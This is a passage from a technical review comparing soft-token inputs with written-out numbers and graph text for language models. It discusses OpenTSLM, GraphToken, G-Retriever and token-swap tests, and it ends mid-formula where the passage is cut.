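*OpenTSLM* (2026) compares soft tokens with written-out numbers more directly, using medical and movement data. Its soft-prompt version cuts a recording into short patches, and an encoder and a small projector turn each patch into one soft token. The encoder takes normalized values, so the prompt gives the original mean and standard deviation as text. The researchers train the encoder and projector and fine-tune the language model with LoRA. They also fine-tune the text baseline with LoRA, which makes the comparison fairer.

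A second version uses cross-attention, and the recording never enters the input sequence. The researchers insert extra layers between those of the frozen language model, and in these layers the text attends to the recording's vectors:

```
output = x + γ · softmax( Q·Kᵀ / √d ) · V
```

Here *x* holds the text's current vectors, which also supply the queries *Q*. The keys *K* and values *V* come from the recording, and *γ* is a learned number that sets how strongly the recording affects the text. Cross-attention has a separate softmax for the recording, so attention to the recording doesn't reduce attention to the text, as it does with soft tokens. A component similar to a Q-Former first compresses a recording of any length to a fixed number of vectors.

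The four tasks are to answer multiple-choice questions about synthetic series, recognise one of eight activities from 2.56 seconds of movement data, identify one of five sleep stages from 30 seconds of brain activity, and answer questions about a ten-second heart recording (ECG). The model must write out its reasoning and end with "Answer:" and a label. All scores below are percentages, and all are F1 scores except for one column of accuracy. The F1 score for a class is high only if the model finds most cases of that class with few false alarms.

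| Input and model | Quiz | Activity | Sleep | Sleep, accuracy | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.33 | 11.49 | 17.48 | 20.00 | 16.47 |
| **Digits, no training** | | | | | |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.01 | 0.00 | 2.14 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.24 | 0.00 | 5.66 | 12.15 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 10.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
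| GPT-4o | 45.32 | 2.95 | 15.47 | 16.02 | 18.19 |
| **Picture of a graph, no training** | | | | | |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.77 | 1.72 | 6.75 | 14.95 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o | 59.24 | 10.83 | 4.82 | 10.75 | 24.95 |
| **Digits, fine-tuned** | | | | | |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 83.74 | 51.28 | 9.05 | 24.19 | out of memory |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.54 | 60.44 | 5.86 | 14.30 | out of memory |
| Gemma 3 270M | 68.05 | 40.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 | out of memory |
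| Gemma 3 1B | 82.85 | 52.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | out of memory |
| **Soft tokens** | | | | | |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97.50 | 65.44 | 69.88 | 81.08 | 32.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.37 | 64.87 | 54.40 | 72.04 | 33.67 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 40.32 | 1.43 | 7.96 | 5.91 | 1.29 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 87.29 | 40.52 | 30.99 | 36.56 | 27.86 |
| **Cross-attention** | | | | | |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 94.08 | 62.93 | 49.33 | 67.31 | 34.62 |
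| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.14 | 62.77 | 45.45 | 69.14 | 40.25 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 77.86 | 57.75 | 51.38 | 68.49 | 32.71 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 92.56 | 65.44 | 43.69 | 60.67 | 35.31 |

When untrained models scored zero, it was mostly because they didn't answer in the required form. One Gemma model responded to a sleep recording by repeating "Please do not use the word 'sleep' in your response" until it ran out of space, and another began counting upwards from 1. Comparing soft tokens with these models would show little about how well a language model can read digits, so the relevant comparison is with the fine-tuned models.

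Soft tokens beat fine-tuned digits in only five of eight comparisons, which tested four models on both the quiz and activity recognition. Cross-attention beat fine-tuned digits in all eight, so the claim in the paper's abstract that its models "consistently outperform baselines" is true of cross-attention but not of soft tokens. Both Llama models did better with soft tokens than with digits on both tasks. Gemma 3 1B did better on the quiz but worse on activity recognition, and Gemma 3 270M did far worse on both. The researchers attribute Gemma's results to its shorter context window. That can't explain the activity recognition results, because three channels of 128 readings make at most 384 soft tokens, too few to fill the window. Small models may have trouble learning to use soft tokens.

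Llama 3.2 1B with soft tokens and Gemma 3 1B with cross-attention have the same reported F1 (65.44) and accuracy (71.48%) on activities. This looks like a copying error, since such a match is unlikely across 8,222 test recordings.

### Why did fine-tuned text score 9.05 on sleep?

The most striking gap in the table is on sleep stages, where the best fine-tuned text model scored 9.05 and the best soft-token model scored 69.88. The text model did worse than random guessing, so a model whose only problem was reading the numbers should have scored higher.

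The metric is part of the explanation. The F1 scores appear to be unweighted averages over the classes, since that calculation reproduces the 17.48 given for guessing. Such an average gives the rarest stage, with 51 of the 930 test recordings, as much weight as wakefulness, with 421. A model that always answered "Wake" would have an accuracy of 45.3% but an F1 of 12.5.

The text model did worse than that on both measures, which suggests that many of its answers weren't valid labels. The paper doesn't report how many. A model that answered "Wake" for a random 53% of the recordings and gave no valid answer for the rest would have an accuracy of 24.0% and an F1 of 9.8, close to the 24.19% and 9.05 in the table.

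The input length probably caused much of this failure. The text version puts a space between digits so that each becomes its own token. The researchers report that 12,000 ECG readings take 80,000 tokens. At that rate, the 3,000 readings in a sleep recording would take roughly 20,000 tokens, and the 384 readings in an activity recording would take roughly 2,600. Models fine-tuned on the text version did reasonably well on the shorter activity recordings. They also had only 7,434 sleep recordings to train on, compared with 68,542 activity recordings.

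The prompt may also have left out useful information. The sleep prompt printed in the paper gives both the mean and standard deviation as 0.0000, presumably because the original readings were tiny fractions of a volt. Since the readings were rescaled, the prompt doesn't show how strong the signal was, which could help identify deep sleep, known for its large, slow waves.

The soft-token result on sleep is therefore impressive for long signals, but it is weak evidence about whether tokenisers damage individual numbers. It isn't very stable either, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 15 points lower than the 1-billion one. When the researchers replaced their own encoder with Chronos-2, a frozen pretrained forecasting model, the best scores were 68.33 on sleep and 67.64 on activity.

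### Memory

Soft tokens shorten the input, but they still take up space in it. These are the peak amounts of graphics memory during training, in gigabytes:

| Model | Quiz | Activity | Sleep | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, soft tokens | 4.4 | 9.6 | 15.9 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cross-attention | 20.5 | 22.0 | 21.6 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, soft tokens | 8.1 | 14.3 | 20.3 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, cross-attention | 61.1 | 63.5 | 63.4 | 71.6 |

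Fine-tuning on the ECG recordings as text would have needed more than 100 gigabytes of memory for a single example. Soft tokens made this task possible, and cross-attention needed little memory for it with the smaller Llama. On the other tasks, soft tokens needed less memory than cross-attention with both Llama models.

In a test with random data, the smaller Llama with soft tokens needed 29.5 gigabytes of memory for one series of 10,000 readings and 93.3 for two, and ran out of memory with three. The cross-attention version needed between 20.4 and 21.0 gigabytes with up to five series. The paper calls the growth for soft tokens exponential, but the memory attention needs grows with the square of the input length, which is much slower.

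With no extra training, GPT-4o did better on the quiz, activities and ECGs when given a picture of the graph than when given digits. On sleep it did better with digits, although both scores were below what guessing would achieve. Models that accept images usually convert them into vectors that act much like soft tokens, so these results mildly support avoiding digits when a signal is long. However, a picture loses most of the data's precision, and GPT-4o's scores were still far below those of the trained systems.

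### Ten-digit numbers

Zhuang and colleagues ran the experiment that most directly addresses splitting numbers. Frozen models worked out √x · √y from examples, each of which gave two ten-digit numbers and the whole-number part of the answer. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a smaller average relative error when each input was one soft token than when it was written in digits. The paper shows the size of the gain only in charts.

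These soft tokens were less continuous than the name suggests. In each number's list of 100 zeros and ones, every digit has ten entries, and only one of them is 1. When the linear projector multiplies this list by a matrix, it just picks out one row for each digit and adds up the ten rows:

```
s = w(position 1, digit 1) + w(position 2, digit 2) + … + w(position 10, digit 10)
```

This is a lookup in a table with 100 entries, much like the lookup for ordinary digit tokens. But each digit has a separate vector for each position, which makes its place value explicit, and the ten vectors are added into one.

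The raw lists of zeros and ones don't put similar numbers close together. Changing any one digit moves the list by the same distance, so 1,000,000,000 is as far from 1,000,000,001 as it is from 2,000,000,000. The numbers 1,999,999,999 and 2,000,000,000 differ by only 1, but every digit is different, so their lists are as far apart as two lists can be. After training, the projected vectors for similar numbers were close together, so the projector must have learned this from its training tasks.

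The projector was trained on reconstruction and addition, so it had never seen the square-root function, and the language model had to work that out from the examples. That counts in the method's favor, but the version with written digits got no comparable training. The projector might help because of its training on arithmetic with ten-digit numbers, because the place values are explicit, or because each number takes up a single position, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

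For tasks with text as input, Zhuang and colleagues controlled for the effect of training by comparing their vectors with a static soft prompt, trained on the same task and placed before the ordinary text. They say this control can't be applied to other kinds of data, but they could have placed a soft prompt before written digits in the same way.

On the text datasets, results depended heavily on training. With a projector that had only general pretraining, replacing a passage with one vector did worse than ordinary text examples on six of seven datasets. On a dataset of emotions in tweets, it scored 41.2% against 55.2%. After training on the task, the projector version scored 85.2% on the tweets and beat text examples on all seven datasets. The static soft prompt scored 74.2% on the tweets, so training a few vectors while leaving the input as text also accounts for about two thirds of the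 apparent 30-point advantage over text examples.

### What about ordinary table rows?

No 2026 study appears to have compared giving a pretrained language model the rows of an ordinary table as soft tokens with giving it the same rows as text. *Towards Pretraining Text Encoders for TabPFN* (Tajjar, Pfefferle and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier "TableGPT-style systems", which project tables into a language model's token space, as an inspiration. Its own adapter does the reverse, turning text cells into tokens for TabPFN, which already handles numbers well.

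The closest earlier evidence is from TP-BERTa, which did worse on most tables when its numbers were written as text. But TP-BERTa is built on a much older text model and fine-tuned for each table, and its design may have disadvantaged the text version.

Results from sensors may not carry over to tables. The diabetes patient's five values take only 13 to 20 tokens in CSV format, so soft tokens can't save much space unless the prompt also holds hundreds of labelled rows. Neighbouring readings in a sensor recording measure the same thing, so an encoder can learn one kind of pattern for all of them. But a table's columns measure different things, such as glucose and age, so an encoder trained on that table would have to learn each column separately, possibly from very few patients.

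### What would a fair comparison look like?

A fair comparison would train two identical copies of a language model on the same examples, with the same values and column names and a similar number of trainable weights. The only difference would be whether a value such as "122" enters as digits or as a vector. Researchers would tune the settings of both versions equally and repeat the training several times.

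Training the text version properly makes a large difference. *MoMaTune* tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on eight datasets in which 339 of 340 columns were numeric, keeping every number as ordinary text. Before any training on these data, the model filled in a missing value to within 10% only about a tenth of the time (0.106), half as often as a simple median-based baseline (0.212). Training the model to predict the next token in unlabelled rows raised its score to 0.401.

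That training also made the model more sensitive to the size of numbers. In one test, the researchers changed either the first or the fourth digit after the decimal point and measured how far the model's internal vector for the row moved. Changing the first digit alters the value 1,000 times as much as the same change to the fourth. Before training, it moved the vector only 2.08 times as far as changing the fourth digit did, but after training it moved the vector 17.82 times as far. *VRLLM* also reports signs that its fine-tuned model learned some of the order among values it saw only as digits.

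A good test also needs a control with meaningless soft tokens, because adding vectors that contain no data can still change a model's answers. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) added random vectors to maths problems, matching their average and spread to those of real token embeddings. The vectors raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on one benchmark from 34.4% to 61.6%, but a chat format the model wasn't trained for had been lowering its score. Models with a suitable format gained little or nothing. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 85.75% to 76.3% when the random vectors came before the question.

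The effect may be smaller in tasks with one-word answers, since the paper attributes it to greater variety at the start of the model's written reasoning. But in the molecule experiments with Llama 3.1 70B, random noise also improved predictions, about as much as real chemical vectors did. Soft tokens from the wrong patient would be a better control than noise, because they would have the right size and format but the wrong data.

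None of the three main studies meets the full standard:

| Comparison | Same model? | Same information? | Same training? | What else differs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: Fourier or tokenised prices | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only the Fourier version was tuned | Both also have prices as text |
| *OpenTSLM*: soft tokens or fine-tuned digits | Yes | Nearly | LoRA in both, plus a trained encoder for soft tokens | Input length |
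| Zhuang and colleagues: one vector or ten digits | Yes | Yes | No, only the projector was trained | Explicit place values |

The activity task in *OpenTSLM* comes closest to a fair comparison. For this task, the paper fine-tunes each base model on the same recordings, either as soft tokens or as written-out numbers, and the text is short enough for the model to handle. The soft-token version still has an advantage because its encoder had warm-up training on 38,400 quiz questions and 80,000 captioned series. Soft tokens raised accuracy from 62.7% to 71.5% with Llama 3.2 1B and from 66.9% to 67.9% with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, but lowered it with both Gemma models.

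## Do models use the graph information in soft tokens?

A soft-token system can score well even if its language model doesn't use the data in the tokens, because the rest of the prompt and the training also raise accuracy. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on graphs, where the model's use of the tokens depends on what else the prompt contains. A trained model can use soft tokens to answer questions about a graph's edges when those edges appear nowhere else in the prompt. But if the prompt also describes the graph in text, the model mostly relies on the text, and the soft token acts much like a static prompt.

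### Soft tokens without the text

GraphToken, which counted nodes almost perfectly from soft tokens alone, did much less well on other tasks. Perozzi and colleagues attached its graph neural network to a frozen PaLM 2, a Google model, and compared it with several ways of giving PaLM 2 the graph as text and with a static soft prompt that had no graph. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Task | Text, no examples | Best text prompt | Static prompt, no graph | GraphToken |
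|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the nodes | 21.7 | 27.6 | 5.6 | 99.6 |
| Count a node's neighbours | 14.0 | 29.2 | 9.8 | 96.2 |
| Count the edges | 12.4 | 12.8 | 1.8 | 42.6 |
| Count the triangles | 1.5 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 34.8 |
| List a node's neighbours | 14.7 | 15.8 | 6.8 | 26.4 |
| Is there an edge? | 44.5 | 44.5 | 54.4 | 73.8 |
| Is there a cycle? | 76.0 | 76.0 | 83.2 | 95.6 |
| Is there a path? | 84.9 | 84.9 | 83.8 | 93.2 |
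| Length of the shortest path | 11.5 | 40.4 | 46.2 | 63.8 |

The static prompt can do little more than learn the most common answer, yet it beat every text prompt on four of the nine tasks. Perozzi and colleagues trained the static prompt but did no training with the text prompts, so the text scores are easy to beat.

GraphToken's two best results are for counts that the encoder can compute by itself. The encoder behind the 99.6% result pools the nodes' vectors and ignores the edges. GraphToken reached only 26.4% on listing a node's neighbours, which requires the soft tokens to convey several separate facts. Fatemi and colleagues had got 53.8% on this task from PaLM 62B without further training, by writing each node's neighbours in one sentence, although the two models differ.

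The encoders' vectors contain more than the answers used in training. Perozzi and colleagues used vectors from an encoder trained to count triangles to predict whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that its nodes fall into two groups with edges only between the groups. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier was right 95.0% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. However, the two tasks are closely related, since a graph with a triangle can't be bipartite. The test also didn't involve the language model, so it doesn't show that the model can use the extra information.

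### When the text version gets training too

Shirai, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, made a fairer comparison. They trained every version of Phi-4-mini, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on the same 12,000 questions about graphs of 20 to 100 nodes. The training answers included the steps of the solution, and the researchers balanced the answers so that guessing would score poorly. They then tested each version on graphs of familiar size and on graphs of 140 to 160 nodes. The accuracies below are in per cent:

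| Method | Count nodes | Count a node's edges | Is there a path? | Count nodes, larger | Count a node's edges, larger | Is there a path?, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, with LoRA | 100 | 100 | 98.2 | 75.8 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Text + static soft prompt | 99.8 | 99.6 | 97.8 | 66.2 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| Graph tokens, edges not in text | 99.0 | 76.2 | 95.8 | 0.4 | 15.8 | 25.4 |
| Text + graph tokens | 100 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 47.8 | 87.4 | 85.2 |
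| Guessing | 10 | 15 | 50 | 10 | 15 | 50 |

The 95.8% on path questions is good evidence that a model can use a graph's structure from soft tokens, because the edges appeared nowhere else in the prompt. The model may have succeeded because it was trained to write out its search edge by edge, so the loss rewarded soft tokens that preserved the edges. The 99.0% for counting nodes is much weaker evidence, since the prompt still listed every node by name.

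The graph tokens failed on larger graphs. Shirai and colleagues think this is largely because their encoder has a fixed number of places for nodes, and the places after the hundredth never had edges in training. The model could still have counted the nodes from the list in the prompt. The version with a static soft prompt counted them correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the version with graph tokens.

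Adding graph tokens to the full text didn't help either. Compared with a static soft prompt, results were about the same on graphs of familiar sizes and 7 to 18 points worse on larger graphs.

### Why G-Retriever's accuracy can't settle the question

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, also give a model the same graph twice. Their system first retrieves the part of the graph most relevant to the question. This matters for WebQSP, a set of questions about facts in the Freebase database, because an average WebQSP graph would take about 100,000 tokens as text. Retrieval cuts this to 610. A graph neural network then computes a vector for each remaining node, and the system averages these vectors and passes the result through the projector to make one soft token. The frozen Llama 2 7B receives

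```
[ graph token ; the same nodes and edges as text ; question ]
```

A correct answer could therefore come from either copy. To separate their effects, He and colleagues removed one component at a time. The full system answered 70.5% of the WebQSP questions correctly, compared with 54.6% without the graph encoder and 57.0% without the text. They concluded that the two copies complement each other.

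But removing the encoder also changed how the soft prompt was trained. According to Di Francesco and colleagues, that version used an ordinary static prompt, with vectors trained directly instead of through a projector. The drop could come from this change, even if the graph token gave the model no information about the graph.

### What happened when researchers swapped the tokens

In October 2026, Di Francesco and colleagues tested this on WebQSP and two other datasets, SceneGraphs and ExplaGraphs. SceneGraphs contains questions about the objects in a picture that is described as a graph. In ExplaGraphs, the model decides whether one argument supports or counters another, using a small graph of the reasoning.

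The soft tokens for different graphs were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity between 0.985 and 0.998 across three graph encoders and two language models, with and without LoRA. The encoders' own vectors had similarities of only 0.42 to 0.69, so most of the similarity arose in the projector.

Each token was the sum of a large part common to all graphs and a part specific to its graph, which was 4 to 12% as long. The small part could still be useful, because a network can learn to subtract a constant. On SceneGraphs, a linear probe recovered some information from the graph-specific part. When the probe ranked 1,000 graph descriptions by how well they matched a token, the right one had a median rank of 248, compared with 500 by chance.

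To find out whether the language model used this part, the researchers replaced the tokens in the trained system without changing any weights. They also trained a separate version in which a learned constant, the same for every graph, went through the same projector. These are the scores with Llama 2, in per cent:

| Soft token | WebQSP | SceneGraphs | ExplaGraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real one | 70.33 | 81.35 | 85.56 |
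| Average over the training graphs | 68.49 | 81.00 | 85.38 |
| From another question | 69.41 | 80.15 | 84.30 |
| All zeros | 10.69 | 11.30 | 3.61 |
| The real one, graph text removed | 41.34 | 30.20 | 66.43 |
| Average, graph text removed | 42.38 | 30.65 | 65.52 |
| Learned constant, trained separately | 71.25 | 81.40 | 85.56 |

Replacing the real token with the average token or with another question's token made little difference. Di Francesco and colleagues count only statistically significant differences of more than 2 points, because scoring the same weights twice on WebQSP changed the result by 1.04 points. None of these replacements reached that threshold. Only the all-zero token, which also removes the part the tokens share, seriously hurt performance.

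Removing the text lowered scores by 19 to 51 points. Some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar prompt, because the system always had the text during training. Even without the text, the system scored about as well with the average token as with the real one.

The learned constant matched or beat the real token on all three datasets without access to a graph, which undermines the case for complementary copies. On WebQSP, a static prompt scored 52.21 when trained directly, and the constant scored 71.25 when trained through a projector. A gap larger than the one He and colleagues found can therefore arise without graph information. It isn't clear why the projector helps so much. The projector also raises the number of trainable weights from about 41,000 to 10.5 million.

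The individual part did have a tiny effect. Giving the system another question's token on WebQSP raised the loss on the correct answer by 0.018 per token, which lowers the probability of each correct token by about 1.8%. Qwen2.5-3B is a clearer exception. Its tokens on ExplaGraphs had a similarity of 0.998, but giving it a token from another graph lowered its score by 4.5 points. Near-identical tokens therefore suggest, but don't prove, that a model ignores the differences.

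Later systems have the same problem. Di Francesco and colleagues tested versions of three of them, GRAG, GRETPool and GraSP, some with up to 100 soft tokens per graph. Average similarity was at least 0.998 in all of them, and swapping tokens never changed the score by more than 1 point while the text was present. These tests used only WebQSP and one training run per system.

Petkar and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with made-up subway maps in *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?*. All the systems received the map as text. On reasoning questions, such as finding the shortest path between two stations using only air-conditioned lines, systems with a graph encoder did no better than a language model with a static soft prompt.

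### Two suspected causes

Di Francesco and colleagues suspect both G-Retriever's sigmoid projector, which gives every token a large shared component, and the training loss, which doesn't push the tokens apart when the text already contains the graph. To test both explanations on ExplaGraphs, the researchers replaced the sigmoid with GELU, and in some versions they trained the encoder separately first and then froze it:

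| Encoder | Projector | Token similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers | Sigmoid | 0.997 | 85.56 |
| Trained on answers | GELU | 0.914 | 73.29 |
| Trained separately, then frozen | Sigmoid | 0.992 | 84.48 |
| Trained separately, then frozen | GELU | 0.323 | 57.76 |

Only the two changes together produced clearly different tokens, and they lowered accuracy to 57.76%, about the same as always giving the more common answer (58.8%). With one soft token, the system apparently couldn't both steer the model's answers and represent the graph.

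The sigmoid can't be the whole explanation, because GraSP's tokens also collapse and its projector uses tanh, which is centred on zero. The problem isn't specific to graphs either, since the tokens were even more alike when the researchers replaced the graph encoder with a small network that took the question as input.

*Toward Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models with Reconstructive Graph Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes changing the loss. Besides answering correctly, the system has to reconstruct information about the graph from the vectors that the language model computes at the graph tokens' positions:

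```
total loss = loss on the answer + loss on reconstructing the graph
```

A token that was the same for every graph would do badly on the second term. Di Francesco and colleagues didn't test this kind of loss, so their results may not apply to systems that use it.

### A repair and its cost

Their own repair has two stages. In stage one, they train the graph encoder without the language model. The encoder receives the graph and the question, and its output *h* has to be closer to a text embedding *s* of the correct answer than to the embeddings *s_j* of about 2,000 other answers:

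```
loss = −log [ exp(cos(h, s)/0.07) / ( exp(cos(h, s)/0.07) + Σ_j exp(cos(h, s_j)/0.07) ) ]
```

Dividing the similarities by 0.07 magnifies small differences, so a correct answer with a similarity of 0.5 counts about 73 times as much as a wrong one with a similarity of 0.2. ExplaGraphs has only two possible answers, too few to tell graphs apart, so its target is the text description of the graph.

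In stage two, the researchers freeze the encoder and train a GELU projector on the usual answer loss. They also add a second soft token, a learned constant, to do the work of a static prompt. With this repair, the average similarity between graph tokens fell to between 0.10 and 0.20. The effect on accuracy varied:

| Model and dataset | G-Retriever | Repaired | Repaired, token from another graph |
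|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, WebQSP | 70.33 | 69.90 | 67.94 |
| Llama 2 7B, SceneGraphs | 81.35 | 72.50 | 67.20 |
| Llama 2 7B, ExplaGraphs | 85.56 | 85.74 | 84.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, WebQSP | 57.13 | 65.79 | 63.70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SceneGraphs | 76.05 | 72.65 | 66.15 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ExplaGraphs | 74.37 | 83.94 | 84.30 |

On SceneGraphs, both repaired models clearly depend on the graph token, and both are less accurate than before. On ExplaGraphs, Qwen gained almost 10 points, but a token from the wrong graph didn't lower its score, so the gain can't come from graph information in the token. Most of Qwen's 9-point gain on WebQSP probably doesn't come from graph information either, since a token from the wrong graph lowered its score by only 2 points.

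An approach that takes fewer resources is to make the text less reliable, so that the model needs the token. The researchers hid 40% of the edges in the text during training on WebQSP. The tokens did become different from one another, but with the full text restored, the system scored 2 points higher with tokens computed from other graphs' node features than with tokens from the correct graph. It had apparently learned to work with missing text without learning to use the token.

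### Different tokens can still go unused

On ExplaGraphs, the repaired tokens contain information about the graph. A linear probe gave the right graph description a median rank of 41 out of 277, compared with 139 by chance. Llama 2 made no measurable use of this information, even when the researchers removed the text.

A token can also affect the answer without carrying graph information. Di Francesco and colleagues tested a variant for WebQSP in which they blanked out the features that identify each node, which left the encoder little besides the question and the pattern of edges. This variant scored 72.73, higher than the full repair, and lost 6 points when they replaced its tokens with the average. Its tokens seem to have carried a guess at the answer based on the question.

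A token from the wrong graph can lower a model's score a lot even when the right token helps little, if at all. On SceneGraphs, replacing the correct token with one from another graph lowered the repaired Llama 2 system's score by 5.3 points, but replacing it with the average token lowered it by only 1.4, a difference that could be chance. The larger drop shows that the model used the token, but the correct token was hardly better than the uninformative average.

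### How to test a soft-token system

These tests would work for any data that an encoder turns into soft tokens. For the diabetes patients, the procedure would be:

1. *Measure the noise.* Score the trained system twice without changing anything. Ignore later differences that are no larger than the gap between these two runs.
2. *Compare the tokens.* Compute the average cosine similarity between different patients' tokens, both before and after the projector.
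3. *Mean.* Replace every token with the average over the training patients. If the score stays the same, the system gains little from patient-specific information in the token.
4. *Swap.* Give each patient another patient's token and leave the rest of the prompt alone.
5. *Corrupt.* Change one part of the data and recompute the token. Shuffling only the glucose column between patients tests whether the system uses glucose. For a graph, rewire the edges or substitute another graph while keeping the question.
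6. *Constant.* Train a second system with a learned constant in place of the data, using the same projector and settings. If it scores as well, the data in the token isn't improving the predictions.

If the prompt also contains the data as text, repeat steps 3 to 5 without the text. Only the constant test requires new training.

Swapping soft tokens between patients can look harmless when there are few possible answers. About 35% of the patients have diabetes, so two random patients have the same label 0.35² + 0.65² = 54.5% of the time. Even a system that was always right and relied entirely on its soft token would score 54.5% after a random swap. Weaker reliance might change the score by only a point or two, which is two or three patients in a test set of 150. The loss on the correct answer is a more sensitive measure because it changes even when the final answer doesn't.

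The mean test has a different weakness, which is that averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. If the tokens all have the same length and an average similarity of 0.14, their mean is about √0.14 = 37% as long. Length alone can affect the result. Halving the length of G-Retriever's tokens without changing their direction lowered its ExplaGraphs score by 8 points. A tester could rescale the mean to the usual token length, or rely more on swaps, which use real tokens.

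### When the soft token is the only source

Di Francesco and colleagues removed the graph's text from trained systems but never retrained G-Retriever without it. The collapse they found therefore applies mainly to systems trained with the graph as both text and soft tokens.

Models can learn to use soft tokens when the text doesn't repeat the same data. GraphToken and Shirai and colleagues' version without edges in the text both scored far above guessing, which they could not have done with the same token for every graph. The sleep-stage results in *OpenTSLM* are another example, since the text prompt contained only summary statistics of each recording.

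A single graph token may still carry little detail. He et al. trained a model that received one graph token and no graph text, then asked it to list the nodes and edges that supported its answers about pictures. Only 31% of the nodes and 12% of the edges it listed were in the graph, compared with 77% and 76% for G-Retriever. When asked what animal was in the bushes, the model answered "deer" and invented a matching node, but the graph contained an elephant.

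Petkar and colleagues tested an intermediate case, in which the prompt contains a paper's own text but only the soft token carries information about its neighbours in the citation network. On the Cora dataset, Llama 3 8B sorted 86.7% of papers into the right field with a graph token and 28.7% with a static soft prompt. A linear classifier on the graph tokens did nearly as well as the whole system, so the encoder had already separated most of the papers by field. On four other datasets, the graph token and the static prompt scored within 2 points of each other.

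However, the 28.7% looks too low. *ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got 65.7% on Cora from Llama 3.1 8B, with no training, by describing each paper and its neighbours in text. The neighbours may account for some of the difference, but a trained model should get more than 28.7% from the paper's own text, so the graph token probably helps less than it appears to.

*ZeroGAR* also tested five graph-token models on altered data. Changing the edges lowered their accuracy by an average of 2.45% relative to the original, while rewriting the nodes' text lowered it by 20.27%. This fits the idea that such models depend more on text than on structure, but the two kinds of change aren't equally severe. Some of the models also had little accuracy to lose. For example, LLaGA scored 14.8% on Cora, where guessing among the seven classes would give about 14%.

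Xu and colleagues' recommender is the system most like G-Retriever for numeric features, since it also receives prices both as text and as soft tokens. A learned constant might have raised its score as much as the price tokens did. The swap and constant tests would show how much of the gain comes from the prices.

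## When is text, a tool or a tabular model the better choice?

Strong alternatives to soft tokens on ordinary tables include fine-tuning a language model on rows written as text, having a language model write code that fits a classifier, and using a model built for tables. Generated code and tabular models have the best benchmark results, and neither requires access to a language model's internal vectors. Soft tokens make most sense when the input is a long signal and the answer has to be in words.

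### Who can use soft tokens?

Training a soft prompt requires access to the model's parameters and its input embeddings, as *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) points out. Anyone who downloads an open model has both, but most commercial services give their customers neither.

Using soft tokens after training requires only a server that accepts vectors. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains how to mix blocks of vectors with text in a chat message. The feature is off by default, and the documentation says to enable it only for trusted users. Vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server, so a company that serves the public has good reason to leave the feature off.

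NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* presents the same feature as a way to protect privacy, since an application can send vectors instead of sensitive text. The protection is weaker than it seems, because anyone with the model's embedding matrix can match an ordinary token embedding to its token, and anyone with a linear projector's weights can usually recover the patient's values.

*Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) notes that training on someone else's server also often means sharing private data with the provider. The paper proposes making a small copy of the large model, training the prompt on it locally, and using public data to help transfer the prompt to the large model, though the provider would still have to cooperate.

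Commercial access to fine-tuning is also shrinking. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. It also shuts down fine-tuned models when it shuts down their base models, which for GPT-4.1 is on 14 January 2027. A team that wants to train on its own rows therefore increasingly needs an open model, whether it uses text or soft tokens.

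### Changing models and checking the input

A team can copy a text prompt to a new model, but soft prompts don't normally transfer, according to *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026). A team that uses soft prompts therefore usually has to retrain its projector when it changes models.

Soft prompts do sometimes transfer between models. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports loading soft prompts trained on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images, into the newer Qwen3.5-9B without changes. They helped in some subject areas but not in others. On 18 of 20 datasets, they worked better in the new model than a written description of the same prompt. These prompts were static, though, whereas a projector has to produce a usable vector for every patient.

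A doctor who wants to check that the model received a glucose reading of 122 can find it in a text prompt, but people can't read soft tokens. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* describes a model that turns soft prompts into readable text, but it works with prompts for one version of Llama, and other models would probably need their own translators. A description of the prompt's general instruction also wouldn't let the doctor check the glucose reading.

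### Fine-tuning on written-out rows

Hayat, Tridle and Hasan (2026), in *From Numbers to Narratives*, report that a small language model trained on text can beat boosted trees at finding rare cases. They had GPT-4o turn each row's values into a description, for example of a machine that makes a medium-quality product at an air temperature of 302 kelvin. They added reworded copies of the rare cases, then fine-tuned DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters. On a dataset of 10,000 machine records, its F1 score for failures was 78.76%, compared with 71.34% for XGBoost.

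However, the paper's figures don't fit together. The F1 score for failures is

```
F1 = 2·caught / (2·caught + missed + false alarms)
```

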